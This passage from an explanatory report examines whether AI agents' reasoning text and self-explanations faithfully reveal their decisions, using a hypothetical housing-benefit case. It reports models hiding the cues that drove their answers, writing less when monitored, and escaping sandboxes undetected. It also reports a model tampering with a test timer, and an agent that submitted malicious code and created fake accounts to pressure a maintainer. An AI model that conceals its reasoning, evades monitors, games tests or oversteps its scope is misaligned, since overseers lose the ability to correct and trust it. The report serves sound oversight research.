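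The model's written reasoning can, though, include steps that didn't affect its answer and omit factors that did. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe post-hoc rationalisation, in which the prompt has already settled the answer and the model writes a justification that leads up to it. They also describe models that need the extra computation that writing more text provides, but whose words don't reflect that computation. Researchers who measured models' internal activity have found that some models settle on an answer early but keep writing out reasoning.

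Both possibilities matter in the variant of Novak's case where an old note about an undeclared partner tips the agent towards refusal. The agent might write, "The note suggests a second income, so I should apply the limit strictly," which would give Novak her evidence. Or reading the note might be enough to settle the refusal, and the agent might then write out only her income and the limit, both correct. The official would see a calculation that leads to a decision, and reading the text more carefully wouldn't reveal the note's influence. To find out which kind of text a model tends to write, researchers change something and see what happens.

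### Hint tests

A hint test plants a cue that points to a particular answer, then checks whether the model's reasoning text mentions it. The basic version has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor prefers option C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
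4. Count how many of those have reasoning text that mentions the hint.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) traces this line of work to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that biased features of a prompt could influence language models without the models acknowledging it in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used planted hints to test models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. These models also often failed to mention the hints that had driven their answers, with faithfulness rates as low as 25% for some kinds of hint.

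Such a percentage needs correcting before it means much. Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 questions, each with and without a hint. The model switches to the hinted option on 300 of them, and its reasoning text mentions the hint in 120 of those 300, so the raw score is 40%.

This is unfair to the model, because models often answer the same question differently on different runs. To measure this, the researcher runs the questions again without any hint and finds that the model switches to the same options in 60 cases. About 60 of the 300 switches would therefore have happened anyway, and in those cases the hint had no influence for the model to report. With $m$ mentions, $c$ switches and $r$ switches expected by chance, the corrected score is

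$$F = \frac{m}{c - r} = \frac{120}{300 - 60} = 50\%$$

The correction assumes that the model never mentioned the hint in the 60 chance cases. If it mentioned the hint in all of them, only 60 mentions would be left for the other 240 cases, and the score would be 25%. The researcher can't tell which switches happened by chance, so the score could be anywhere from 25% to 50%. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released code for a filtering method that makes such estimates less sensitive to cases dominated by noise.

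The housing agency could run its own hint test by putting several hundred old applications through the agent twice, with and without a note like the one in Novak's file. Comparing the decisions would show whether such notes cause refusals. Reading the reasoning text would show whether an official could have discovered the effect from a transcript alone.

### Editing the reasoning text

A second family of tests leaves the question alone and changes the reasoning:

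1. Let the model answer normally, and save its reasoning text and its answer.
2. Edit the text, either by cutting it off partway or by changing one step so that it contains an error.
3. Give the model the question together with the edited text, and have it answer from there.
4. Compare the answers over many questions with those from unedited text.

Lanham and colleagues used edits like these in 2023. According to Young's summary, models could still reach correct answers after the researchers disrupted the models' stated reasoning, which suggested that some of it was written after the fact. Ye and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning had less and less influence on the answer beyond about 70–85% of the way through the text.

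In a hypothetical test, the housing agency has its agent reconsider 100 applications it had refused, starting from its own earlier reasoning text. The agent again refuses 96 when the text is unedited, 90 when the second half is removed, and 40 when the income total is changed to a figure below the limit. The agency would learn that the decision usually depends on the written total, and that most of what the agent writes after the total makes little difference.

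The 40 remaining refusals are harder to interpret, because the agent may have decided them without using the total, or it may have spotted the false figure and recalculated without writing that down. A changed answer is better evidence because it shows that the model used the text, but it doesn't show that the text is complete. If the agent refused Novak because of both her income and the note, changing the total could reverse the decision, and the text would pass the test even though it never mentioned the note. Only the hint test would expose the omission. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to publish scores on a set of tests for different failures, and found that none of the three leading American developers does this comprehensively.

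Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure the problem step by step. For every step in a piece of reasoning, they identify the earlier steps that a reader would need in order to derive it. They then measure how far the model's prediction of that step depends on those earlier steps ($D_2$) and how far it depends on the rest of the reasoning ($D_1$). The unfaithful share is

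$$\frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}$$

For example, "refuse" follows from the lines that state Novak's income and the limit. If the model's prediction of "refuse" also depended on an earlier line about a possible partner, that dependence would count towards $D_1$, because the written argument doesn't need that line. The measure takes the question and its attachments as given, so it would miss a note in them that influenced the decision directly.

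The model tended to be less certain of answers with a higher unfaithful share. The link between unfaithful share and correctness was weak or inconsistent, so even if an agent usually makes correct decisions, the agency using it can't infer that its reasoning text is faithful.

### Cues that arrive through tools

Hint tests have usually put the hint in the user's message, but agents get much of their information through tools. The PocketOS agent found its token in a file, and the housing agent would find the caseworker's note in Novak's file. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hint's route affects how faithful the reasoning text is in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*.

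The researchers wrote 100 scenarios, including one about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They added cues about the user's preferences, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative. Some cues summarized the preference plainly, while others were raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it. The same text appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call.

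Gema and colleagues also set a stricter standard than a mention. The reasoning text had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, since a model can mention a preference once and then argue for it throughout without ever acknowledging the connection. If $C$ is the share of answers that follow the preference and $V$ is the share of those whose reasoning text records the decision, the share that follow it without a record is

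$$U = C(1 - V)$$

If half of all answers follow the preference and the text records the decision in 40% of those, $U$ is 30%. To limit the effect of chance, they counted a case only if the model had taken no firm position on the same scenario without a cue.

All 15 open-weight models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool, and also when it was raw material. The gap between the two routes ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Trouble understanding the raw material doesn't seem to explain this pattern. When Gema and colleagues asked 11 of the models directly, each identified the preferred side more than 80% of the time.

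Instructions to the models helped only a little. Asking them to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between routes for seven of the 15 models, in some cases because those models became less open about cues in the user's message. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

The researchers wrote the tool calls into the transcripts in advance, so the models did not choose to look anything up, and a model might write more about something it had searched for itself. They also tested no closed models, which many commercial agents use. Still, the results went in the same direction for every model tested. An official who reads transcripts should expect the reasoning text to be least informative about what the agent read in raw files.

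### Reasoning text compared with the visible answer

Most people see only an agent's answer, and hints appear there even less often than in the reasoning text. Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions, each with six kinds of misleading hint. In 10,506 cases, a model gave the hinted answer instead of the correct one. For those cases, a program searched the reasoning text and the answer separately for words related to the hint.

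| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning text and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning text | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The share of cases with the words only in the reasoning text ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 hinted answers contained the words. Models were fairly open about following a professor's opinion, but much less open about using a hint that presented the answer as leaked or unauthorised information. In 62.7% of cases, that kind of hint came up only in the reasoning text. Young suspects that this is a by-product of training, not deliberate deception. If rewards depend only on the answer, a model may learn to leave suspicious-looking material out of the answer while still using it in the reasoning.

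The figures are rough. Some models would have given the same wrong answers without a hint, and the search can miss paraphrases. It can also overcount, because it looked for words such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which a model might use in ordinary reasoning. Such errors can't easily explain the gap between 55.4% and 0.5%, although reasoning texts are much longer than answers and so are more likely to contain a stray match.

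A model's score can depend heavily on how researchers decide what counts as a mention. In a companion study of the same 12 models, Young had a judge model read the reasoning in full. The judge gave hints attributed to a professor the lowest faithfulness score of any hint type, 53.9%. The keyword search had ranked the same hints as the most openly acknowledged, with no mention anywhere in only 2.4% of cases. A sentence such as "The professor says C, but let me work it out" contains the keyword, but a strict judge might not count it as admitting that the professor's view decided the answer. In another of Young's studies, the choice of classifier alone changed measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points. A regulator therefore can't compare scores from two companies unless both used the same classifier on the same test.

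### METR's reply, and monitorability

In a reply to the results on hints, published by METR in August 2025, Sydney Von Arx and colleagues argued that reasoning text can be informative even when it fails tests of faithfulness, especially when the model needs it to do the task. A model can follow a professor's hint without writing anything down because doing so takes no work. An agent that plans an attack over several days has to keep track of targets, credentials and failed attempts, and would find it much harder to leave these out of its reasoning text.

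The argument shifts attention from faithfulness to monitorability. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. That evidence can include reasoning text, but monitorability also depends on the reader, because the same text may be enough for one monitor and useless to another.

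A text can be monitorable without being faithful. If the PocketOS agent had written "I'll delete this volume to clear the credential error", a monitor could have blocked the command, even if the agent's real reason for choosing deletion was different. A text might also match the computation closely but be too long, or in shorthand too odd, for any monitor to act on it in time.

Companies mostly use other AI models as monitors. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) found that monitors that read reasoning text did better than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Companies could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length and performs equally well. The paper found that this improved monitorability but took more computing power. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the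 monitor the agent's further reasoning also helped.

Real incidents also offer some support. Davies and Bearman report that, according to OpenAI, its system for monitoring reasoning text would probably have caught the attack on Hugging Face if the system had been running. This is the company's own judgement, but it fits with how openly the agents in the attack wrote about what they were doing.

METR's reply is convincing for long and complicated plans, but it helps Novak less. Reacting to a foreign surname or an old suspicion takes no more working out than following a professor's hint, so an agent could do it without writing anything about it. Monitors also can't learn from the reasoning text about a danger that a careless agent never mentions, as in the harmful sessions that Wang and colleagues studied. A monitor could still have caught some of these sessions by reading the tool outputs,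 but it would have had to recognise the hazard without the agent's help.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which has 41 authors from several AI companies, universities and government bodies, took a position close to METR's. It called the monitoring of reasoning text imperfect but promising, warned that such monitoring might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

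### Evidence that monitorability is falling

The warning now looks justified. In May 2026, AISI published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a forecast of how oversight might weaken, drawing on 25 interviews with experts. On 2 December it published measurements from its tests of new models in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. In that report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

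AISI measured how hard a task has to be before a model needs to write its reasoning down, which bears directly on METR's argument. It had models answer mathematics problems without written working. According to the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model.

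Others have measured similar changes. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that the length of tasks that models could complete without reasoning text had doubled roughly every year. At that rate, going from 6 minutes to 40 would take almost three years. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes on a broader set of tasks. The estimate is imprecise because Astra solved nearly every task in the test. The same researchers had previously forecast that models would reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade.

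These times are how long a person would need, so they are only a rough guide to what an agent could do unobserved. Competition mathematics is also a different kind of work from planning a fraud, even if both take a person 40 minutes. But an official would need well under 40 minutes to assess one application for housing benefit. If the result carries over to this kind of work, a model like Astra could decide Novak's case without writing any reasoning, and any reasoning it did write would be weaker evidence of how it had decided.

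AISI also tested monitors that see an agent's actions but not its reasoning. It had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what an agent can reach. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which were 64% of the total, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

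Models may also write differently when they suspect that someone is watching. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was present. Test results, good or bad, may therefore not carry over to ordinary use. AISI concludes that monitoring remains useful, above all where misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

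The companies' own reports mostly agree. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and has added monitoring to all customer sessions in which Astra uses tools. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though it described the reasoning text as still legible and informative. Anthropic's scores are a partial exception. Davies and Bearman note that unfaithful reasoning persists in Anthropic's models but has become less common in the more powerful ones. 凤凰网科技 reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, their reasoning text remained transparent about it.

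### Architectures that reason less in text

Part of the change may come from how developers build models. An ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, runs its calculation through a stack of layers once for each token. A looped transformer runs it through some of those layers several times for each token. It can therefore do more steps of calculation between tokens, and depends less on storing intermediate results as text.

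Press reports in September 2026 suggested that Astra used a looped design, though Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). Von Arx defended the value of reasoning text in 2025 and has since founded Nightingale, the group that investigated the German wiki. Von Arx told Axios that the loss of insight was "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face".

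In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that some changes in architecture improve reasoning without text, but so does making the underlying model better at predicting text. Looping therefore can't be the only cause. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. If they are right, a ban on looped designs would slow the decline in monitorability but not stop it.

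Outsiders have trouble checking how much architecture contributes. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes the first systematic attempt. With some looped models, researchers can vary the number of loops and compare a model with itself. The researchers had to compare the rest with ordinary models of similar size, which is noisier. Few openly available looped models reason well, so researchers may not learn much about a model like Astra by testing them.

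Redwood Research has proposed that companies report, for all their near-frontier models, how many steps of computation the model can take in a row without producing readable text. Third parties would verify the reports, possibly by interviewing employees, so companies wouldn't have to reveal their designs. Developers have accepted the general idea of reporting before. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked for reporting. OpenAI disclosed Astra's lower monitorability and released the model anyway. Such disclosures let regulators know that reasoning text from a new model deserves less weight, but they don't replace the evidence that the text used to provide.

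Some research models reason entirely in internal numbers instead of text. Davies and Bearman found no confirmed case of a frontier model doing this. Someone investigating such a model would have to rely on its actions, its messages and any tests of its internal activity.

### Summaries in place of the raw text

These tests all concern the raw reasoning text, which many users never see. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares what AI companies' documentation offered in May 2026.

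| Company | What customers could see |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The full text or a summary written by a model, depending on the settings. The Fable and Mythos models showed neither by default |
| Google | The model's thinking, in the company's Agent Studio console |
| OpenAI | A summary, and the number of tokens the model had used for reasoning |

Another system writes the summary of an agent's reasoning, and it can leave things out. Suppose the housing agent writes 3,000 words of reasoning, including a single line about the caseworker's note. A summary that reads "Calculated the applicant's income, compared it with the limit and drafted a refusal" would be accurate but would omit the note, the one thing Novak needed to know about. An official who saw only the summary couldn't tell whether the agent had failed to mention the note or the summariser had dropped it. Researchers have the same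 problem when they run hint tests on a model that returns only summaries, which is presumably one reason so many independent tests use open-weight models.

Companies withhold the raw reasoning text because competitors could use it to train their own models, and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Davies and Bearman accept these reasons and propose access only for qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the companies. Several developers have already given METR raw reasoning text from their internal models, for a risk assessment in early 2026. Google DeepMind has said that it may grant such access where this is proportionate to a specific purpose.

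The raw text may need explaining too. When OpenAI published reasoning by some of its misbehaving agents, it printed plain-language interpretations alongside the original. This lets readers check the interpretation against the original, which they can't do with a summary alone. Davies and Bearman suggest that developers rate how easily a person can follow their models' reasoning, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy).

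A public agency's choice of model and settings therefore determines what evidence will exist in a later dispute. If the provider returns only a summary, the agency never receives the raw text and can't keep it. A court would have to request the text from the provider, which may have deleted it or never stored it. The agency could reduce this risk by choosing a model that returns the full text, or by contractually requiring the provider to keep the text for as long as an applicant can appeal.

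## Explanations the agent gives when asked afterwards

An official who has read the transcript of Ms Novak's session may still want to ask the agent, "Why did you refuse application 7731?" The agent will answer fluently within seconds, but how much its answer adds to the transcript depends on what the agent bases it on.

### Where a self-explanation can come from

A model can explain its own action by rereading the visible transcript, as long as it is still in the context. It can use general knowledge from its training about how language models behave and why agencies refuse applications. Or it can introspect, which means reporting an internal state from that state itself. In the variant of the case where Novak's file contains an old note about an undeclared partner, the agent's answer might include all of these sentences:

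| Sentence in the answer | Likely source | Could a different model have written it? |
|---|---|---|
| "I calculated an income of €2,050, which is above the limit." | The transcript | Yes, from the same transcript |
| "I may have treated a one-off payment as regular income, a common mistake for language models." | General knowledge, applied to the transcript | Yes |
| "The caseworker's note made me apply the limit more strictly." | Introspection, or a guess after rereading the file | Yes, but only as a guess |

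The sentence about the note would be the most valuable to Novak, but it doesn't prove that the agent introspected. The note is in the file, and anyone could guess that a suspicion might make a decision stricter. The agency can check this by giving a different model the same transcript and the same question. If that model attributes the decision to the note just as often, the agent's answer may still be right, but an outsider could have given it too. A claim tests introspection only if it goes beyond the transcript and an equally well-informed outsider would tend to get it wrong.

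Most of the claims in the PocketOS explanation are about events, and an official can find out what happened by reading the log instead. The main reason to ask the agent is to learn something the log doesn't contain.

### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a language model has nothing of this kind to offer. The argument runs as follows:

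1. A real explanation of a model's output represents facts about the process that produced it, such as the training data, the weights or the activations (the numbers inside the model as it runs).
2. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and predicts another text token by token, as it would for any other request.
3. During this new run, the model has no access to information about the process that produced the original output.
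4. Without that information, the new text can't reflect the process, accurately or otherwise.
5. Therefore the new text is not a real explanation.

Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't help, since the request may change the answer but still gives the model no access to its own workings. As one example of the danger, Sarkar cites the New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had supplied were real. It answered that they were, and the lawyers filed a brief citing cases that did not exist. Sarkar proposes that chatbots respond to requests for an explanation with a warning that they can't explain their own behaviour, followed by arguments for and against the output.

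The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made a similar case about people in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. They explained their choices by the quality of the stockings, and almost all of them denied that position could have mattered.

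Another experiment they discuss is closer to Novak's case. Participants read a job applicant's file and judged her on qualities such as likeability and intelligence. The researchers varied details of the file, including her looks, her grades and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview, to measure how much each affected the judgements. The participants' accounts of what had influenced them closely matched the guesses of people who had never seen the file, but for most of the judgements, neither matched the measured effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain themselves by applying shared theories of cause and effect rather than by observing their own thinking.

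Their conclusion also exposes a weakness in Sarkar's argument. Shared theories are often correct, so a person who can't observe a process can still describe it accurately. A model could do the same from general knowledge, which makes premise 4 too strong. But a model without access to its own process can't notice when its case is an exception.

Premise 2 is true, but premise 3 doesn't follow from it. The new run uses the same weights as the original one. If the earlier session is still in the context, the model also uses the internal numbers calculated for each earlier token, not just the words. Information about the original process may therefore be available to the model, but only experiments can show whether it uses that information.

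Premise 1 requires more than most people need. Sarkar concedes that people rarely mention neurons when they explain themselves, and that users mostly want to know whether an output is correct and how to fix it. Novak needs to know whether the note affected the decision. The answer is a claim about cause, so it could be false, but it doesn't have to describe the model's activations.

### Evidence that models know something about themselves

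In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed a test that rules out the transcript and general knowledge as sources of the model's answers. They asked models about their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, a model might see the opening words "Near the summits of Mount" and have to state the second character of the text it would write next. If it would have written "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The researchers then gave the same model only the opening words and checked what it wrote. They did not let the models write reasoning text while predicting.

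Without special training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They also trained a different model on as many examples of the first model's behaviour, then tested both on new kinds of task.

| Model whose behaviour they predicted | Accuracy when it predicted itself | Accuracy of the other model |
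|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, but it predicted Llama's behaviour much less accurately than Llama itself did. Giving GPT-4o more examples didn't close the gap, because its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o to behave more like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour more often (35.4% of cases) than its old behaviour (21.7%). A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting its old behaviour.

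Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, internally working out what they would write and then picking out its second character. This would explain why they failed on longer outputs, such as naming the main character of a story they would write. It would also limit what an investigator can learn from this ability, because a model could predict that it would refuse Novak without being able to identify the reason. To test whether the note mattered, it would have to simulate the case again without the note and compare the results.

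One test in the paper is closer to what Novak needs to know than predicting the second character of a word, and in that test the advantage disappeared. After being trained to predict whether it would change its answer if a user asked, "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Llama's predictions were useful, but they showed no special access to whether outside pressure would sway it.

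In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett and colleagues tested more directly whether models can accurately report the reasons for their choices. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays according to randomly generated preferences. A model might learn to weigh natural light in a flat three times as heavily as quiet surroundings. The models could then accurately report how much weight they gave each feature. Further training made the reports more accurate, and the improvement carried over to decisions that the researchers had not trained the models to make.

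The preferences were random, so the model couldn't have inferred them from general knowledge about flats. This is good evidence against premise 3, at least for preferences that a model has recently learned. The model's reports may not count as introspection under Binder and colleagues' definition, which excludes anything that a stronger model could work out from the same training examples. That distinction matters less to a housing agency, which mainly wants the reported weights to be true. However, the agency's agent learned its habits from a vast amount of training rather than from examples with known weights, so nobody has a list of the true weights to check its reports against.

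At least one later study found no evidence of self-knowledge. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, comparing what the models said about sentences with the probabilities they assigned to those sentences. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. Unlike the models in Binder and colleagues' experiment, these models had not been trained in self-prediction, but the same is probably true of most agents that officials will question.

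### Measuring whether explanations help people predict

In most real cases, nobody knows the true reasons in advance. Simulatability avoids this problem by measuring how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on other inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran the largest test of this kind described here:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
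2. The researchers choose a similar question. In most of their datasets, it differs from the original in at most two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question and answer and guesses how the first model will answer the similar question. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the similar question, which shows which guesses were right.

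If $A_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ is its accuracy with it, the simulatability gain is $A_1 - A_0$. A predictor that is already right 95% of the time has little room to improve, so the researchers divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

Suppose the housing agency takes 100 old applications similar to Novak's and asks a predictor which ones the agent will refuse. The predictor gets 80 right when it knows only that the agent refused Novak, and 86 right after it reads the agent's explanation that it counts every payment as monthly income. The gain is 6 percentage points. The normalised gain (NSG) is 6/20, or 30%, because the explanation corrected 6 of the 20 errors. If a different explanation omitted the note and lowered the predictor's score to 76, the NSG would be −20%.

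Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations helped the predictors for every model, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' errors.

Some explanations were highly misleading, which the researchers defined as leading all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in roughly 5–15% of cases, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that with equal numbers it followed a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Anyone who believed the explanation would have wrongly predicted that it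 would let the car continue again, and might have missed the role of gender.

That example is not typical of the misleading explanations. In the income dataset, changing a person's education or occupation made an explanation more likely to mislead, but changing their sex, race or age did not. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly struggled to express how they used the most relevant factors, rather than hiding a bias. But the average NSG was only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% for diabetes, so a good score on medical questions is weak evidence that a model will explain a contested decision well.

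To test whether models' explanations contain self-knowledge that an outsider could not supply, the researchers also replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points on NSG.

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
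|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

Another model's explanations therefore provided about 88–95% of the benefit. Some of the remainder could come from models rereading their own reasoning text. But self-explanations also had an advantage in the Gemma family, whose models don't produce such text, and that is evidence of some introspection. Still, most of the benefit comes from what any competent model can infer from a question and its answer. An agency could get nearly as much from a different model's explanations, and that model may be easier to trust when the agent has done something wrong.

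These results come from yes-or-no questions with short lists of features, not from long sessions with tools. The researchers also varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so only some were given afterwards. They note that the models had no obvious reason to misreport, and that an average isn't enough assurance for a decision where a single failure is serious.

### Asking what would have changed the decision

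The Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that an explanation could state how different data would have changed the result. An agency might ask the agent for that statement. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne et al., 2025) tested whether models can give one by asking them to change an input so that their answer would change, then running them on the changed input. When free to make any change, the models usually succeeded but changed much more than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would work, they often changed too little and gave the same answer as before.

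In Novak's case, the agent might state that it would have approved her if she had no income, which is true but useless. Or it might state that an income of €2,000 would have been low enough, although that is still above the limit. Anyone can spot this error because the rule is written down. If the result depended on the wording of a note, nobody could tell whether the agent's statement was correct without running the case again.

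This finding is compatible with the more positive one. An explanation can improve predictions by indicating which factors matter, without showing where the decision changes. The agency can treat the factors in the agent's explanation as suggestions, but its letter to Novak should report the results of re-running the case, not the agent's estimate of them.

### Whether the tests suit self-explanations

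Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for explanations like these. Their opinion paper returns to the assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified behind such tests, and raises a problem with each:

- A language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and explain itself differently each time, so matching answers are weak evidence of matching reasoning.
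- Removing a comma can change a model's answer, so it is hard to define the similar inputs that some tests compare.
- When researchers delete the words that an explanation calls important, a model may fall back on what it learned in training. Some models still detect a sentiment in a review after researchers have removed every word that expresses one.

The last problem seems less serious than the others. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that if a model gives the same answer without the words it had cited, the explanation was probably unfaithful. They also worry that deletions and invented examples produce unnatural text, to which a model may respond in unusual ways.

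Mayne and colleagues' design avoids part of this, because most of its similar questions are real cases from the same datasets. To measure how much of the shortfall came from inconsistent answers, they also ran Qwen3-32B many times and found its most common answer to each question. A predictor that always guessed those answers would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for explanations. Inconsistency therefore limits the possible score but doesn't explain most of the gap. Sensitivity to small changes in wording is harder to rule out, though using five predictors and several versions of the prompts makes it less likely that the main result is an accident.

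Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also judge explanations by their actionability, meaning how much they help people make informed decisions and take effective action. They suggest treating an explanation as an argument for a human to evaluate, not as a record of how the model decided. An official could check the agent's argument about Novak's income against her bank statements before deciding.

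An actionable explanation must still be faithful, and the paper states explicitly that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. If the agent's explanation left out the caseworker's note, Novak could spend weeks collecting payslips and never challenge the one document that changed the outcome.

### Training models to confess

Developers can try to train models to give a true account when asking isn't enough. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar et al., OpenAI, December 2025) describes doing this with a version of GPT-5. After the model finishes a task, it is asked for a confession that lists the instructions it was meant to follow, assesses whether it followed each one, and reports any doubts. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated on a test isn't penalized for admitting it.

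Ordinary grading can create an incentive to hide failures, and this separation removes it. In OpenAI's example of a successful confession, a model had to make a program run impossibly fast. It tampered with the timer, passed the test, and then admitted the tampering in its confession.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases, including those in which it broke no instruction. If a model with this average broke an instruction in 20% of cases, it would have concealed or missed more than a fifth of its violations. The training improved confessions only modestly, because the model already confessed fairly often when asked in this way.

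Confessions seem to have missed many violations because the model didn't recognise that it had done anything wrong. Training for honesty can't fix this directly, because such a confession already appears sincere. Confessions also give the user a better report after the event but don't prevent the behaviour. They would help with overclaims in agents' final reports, where the evidence is in the transcript. They would help less with the influence of the caseworker's note if the agent had never identified that influence.

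In *Spilling the Beans* (November 2025), Li, Phuong and Tan trained models to admit simple factual errors when asked about them. The training carried over to more serious admissions: the models became much more likely to disclose hidden goals that the researchers had told them to pursue, even under pressure to keep them secret. In these tests the secret goal was written in the model's instructions, so the model could disclose it by repeating what it had read. A harder test would be whether models disclose a goal or bias that they acquired in training and that isn't written down anywhere.

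### The replay of AISI's July incident

In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing for hacking ability acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the agents had access to the open internet and that some of their safety filters were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted, but investigated why the model did this.

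AISI researchers went back to the incident and gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far. In some runs they let it continue, and in others they asked it whether the attack would be harmful. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model said the attack would be harmful when asked, but attacked when left to continue. The researchers then edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall.

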